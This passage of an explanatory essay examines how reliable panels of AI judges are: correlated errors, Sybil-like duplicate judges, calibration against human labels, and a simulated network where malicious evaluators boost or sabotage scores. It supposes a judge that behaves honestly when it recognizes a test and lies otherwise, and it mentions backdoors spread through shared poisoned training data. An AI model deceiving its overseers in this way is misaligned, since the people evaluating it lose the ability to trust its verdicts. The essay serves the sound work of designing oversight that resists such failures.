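The correlations in the second row follow from the effective numbers and the formula. The panels judged different questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

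### Why copies of a model resemble fake accounts

A developer can easily enlarge a panel by asking the same model many times, much as an adversary can open many fake (Sybil) accounts on a news site. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated votes from one model. At those correlations, five votes are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent votes. With Qwen3-1.7B, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

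When several judges run on the same model, the honest fraction α also depends on whether the developer counts judges or models. Suppose seven of ten judges run on one model and the other three each run on a different one. If only the first model is dishonest, three of the four models are honest, but only 30% of the votes are. Giving each model one vote would restore the honest majority.

That works only if different models are separate contributors. Developers train on much of the same web text, and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. If several developers collected the same poisoned pages, their models could carry the same backdoor.

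Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question beyond what the other reports contain. Three analysts may all predict that a firm will default because they read the same credit report, or because each found separate evidence. Their predictions can be identical in both cases, but the second case justifies more confidence. A symmetry argument shows that no rule that uses only the predictions can always tell the two cases apart.

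Bara tested this by having a language model write reports on invented documents. A rule that treated the reports as independent gave a range for the true value. The range contained that value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence. Treating 32 reports as independent makes the range almost six times (√32) narrower, but doesn't reduce any error in the evidence itself.

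Merging reports that look alike does not solve this. In another of Bara's tests, a method of this kind estimated how many separate sources lay behind a set of reports. The estimate moved by 1.4 when the reports presented their evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold.

### Calibrating judges with human labels

A developer can have people label a sample of questions and use these trusted labels to measure how accurate each judge is and which judges fail together. The developer could then give better judges more weight. Weighting the judges raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2%. No weighting could have corrected the panel's answers on the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong.

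Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose between four voting rules, including a plain majority and one that discounts agreement between judges with similar errors. In their strictest test this improved precision by 0.12 percentage points, which could have been chance. A sample of 100 can also miss rare questions that all the judges get wrong. If these make up 1% of all questions, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them.

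Trusted labels can also correct an estimate of how good a model is, by showing how far the judges' marks are off on average. Kohli cites a theorem by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

All of this requires questions that people can answer. Suppose people can check short programs but not long ones. A panel that is honest about both and a panel that lies about the long ones can give identical verdicts on every program that people check, so the labels cannot distinguish the two panels. Judges may also look more independent on easy questions. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges counted as 2.7 independent judges, compared with 2.2 overall.

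People may be able to check some parts of an answer more easily than others. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed with human annotators 96–98% of the time on whether a given step was present. The judges agreed with one another about the quality of the reasoning more than the annotators did, but the highest correlation with the human ranking was only 0.33.

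Adding judges to a panel cannot correct a bias they all share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that averaging more judges moved the result towards a view that the models shared. Two judges were enough to match human ratings of task quality as closely as the study's benchmark required, but no panel size was enough for subjective criteria.

If people label questions that are too hard for them, their mistakes become part of the trusted data. Calibration then favours judges that make the same mistakes. An AI judge that correctly rejects a persuasive but false explanation would lose influence if the human labellers had believed it.

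### When a judge's record stops being useful

A record of past accuracy applies only to the model that was tested, and companies often replace their models. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's model, from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of questions. No release was reliably better than the one before it, and no judge in the study was best on every set. A developer therefore has to test each replacement on the task it will judge. It takes roughly 300 trusted labels to show that a new judge is right 90% of the time rather than 85%.

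A good record is also weaker evidence of honesty if the judge behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Recent frontier models sometimes recognize tests, and their written reasoning shows it. A judge could answer honestly whenever it suspected a test and lie the rest of the time, like an account that builds a good reputation before cheating. If a developer trusts 100 copies of that judge because each has a good record, all 100 could start lying at once.

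If people check a random sample of ordinary verdicts afterwards, as the manager does with the essays, the judge cannot detect which verdicts will be checked. But it could still lie when it detects a question that people cannot answer.

### A network where most evaluators are malicious

Some decentralized networks pay anyone who runs a language model for them, and pay more for better outputs. No central operator grades the outputs, so several evaluators score each one, and their combined score determines the payment. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulated such a network with five small evaluator models. Each output was a news summary or an answer to a question, and three randomly chosen evaluators scored it from 0 to 10.

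Malicious evaluators used one of four attacks. They added random noise to their scores, raised every score (boosting), lowered every score (sabotage), or occasionally made a larger change in a random direction. The simulation combined the scores with a mean, a median, a trimmed mean or a mean weighted by trust.

One of the five evaluators was misleading even without an attack, because it tended to give lower scores to better answers. The mean of the five scores correlated at 0.58 with a separate measure of quality, while the median correlated at 0.75. The other four evaluators were sound, so the fifth had little effect on the median.

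Tian and colleagues tried several malicious shares. With 80% malicious, or four of the five evaluators, the average payment for outputs changed as follows:

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Sabotage | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
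| Boosting | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The attacks did not change the outputs, so a perfect rule would show no change. The median did best when the malicious scores were wrong in random directions and worst when they all shifted in the same direction. With only one honest evaluator, at least two of the three on every job were malicious, and the median moved with them. The mean still gave the honest evaluator's score a third of the weight whenever that evaluator took part. The median and the trimmed mean had identical results because removing the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one.

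Trust weighting made almost no difference. An evaluator gained trust whenever its score was within 5 points of the combined score on a 10-point scale. Without an attack, evaluators were typically 1 or 2 points away, so nearly every evaluator's trust could rise to the maximum. Malicious evaluators also influenced the combined score against which they were judged. Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional tasks with stronger supervision to supply trusted data.

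The evaluators in this simulation had an easier job than most real ones, because they compared each output with a reference answer. The attacks were also simple, and the adversary could not open new accounts.

### Where panels are still useful

Agreement between judges is useful evidence, though weaker than it looks. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they disagreed. A developer could accept the 319 unanimous verdicts and send the other 681 pairs to people. If those people made no mistakes, errors would fall from 280 to 29, but they would have to check about two thirds of the pairs.

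On some tasks, agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence that they are right. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted which of two versions would do better in a trial with real users. The judges agreed with one another far more than with the results. Splitting a panel's 16 votes between two models, or between two prompts, did not clearly improve the panel's unanimous predictions.

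Judges that fail on different questions can improve a panel, though weak ones also add more errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a frontier model's errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of a small open model. On 300 pairs of answers about safety, adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the majority's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. On the earlier set of 400 pairs, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better without the other models, at 93.3%.

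Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they tested, some replacement raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of diversity by 25–56%. The judges they removed were among the strongest but largely duplicated one another. They chose the replacements using the same questions they used to measure the gains, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

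Panels have also helped grade exams with detailed marking guides. *GradeLegal* (2026) found that groups of AI graders were more robust than their individual members on German law exams. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark based on such exams, cites a gain of up to 0.15 over the best single grader in agreement with expert marks, where 1 is perfect agreement. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear gain from combining three or four judges, even with more powerful models.

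A developer can test the panel independently on tasks that a computer can check. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) runs database queries to check whether they are correct and compares the results with the verdicts of AI committees. The committees accept a query only if every judge approves, so one honest judge that spots an error can stop a bad query even if all the others lie. However, a single malicious judge can also block every good query, and errors that every judge misses still get through.

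Golden questions can test AI judges too. For each exam case, *GPBam* gives its judges the official solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives high marks to the other case's solution is clearly unreliable, and this check doesn't require a lawyer to read the answer.

Random spot checks by people work here, as they do for a crowd's labels. The sample must include unanimous verdicts, since people who check only disagreements will miss the errors that all the judges share. If 9% of the unanimous verdicts in a large dataset are wrong, checking 400 of them at random will usually estimate that rate to within three percentage points.
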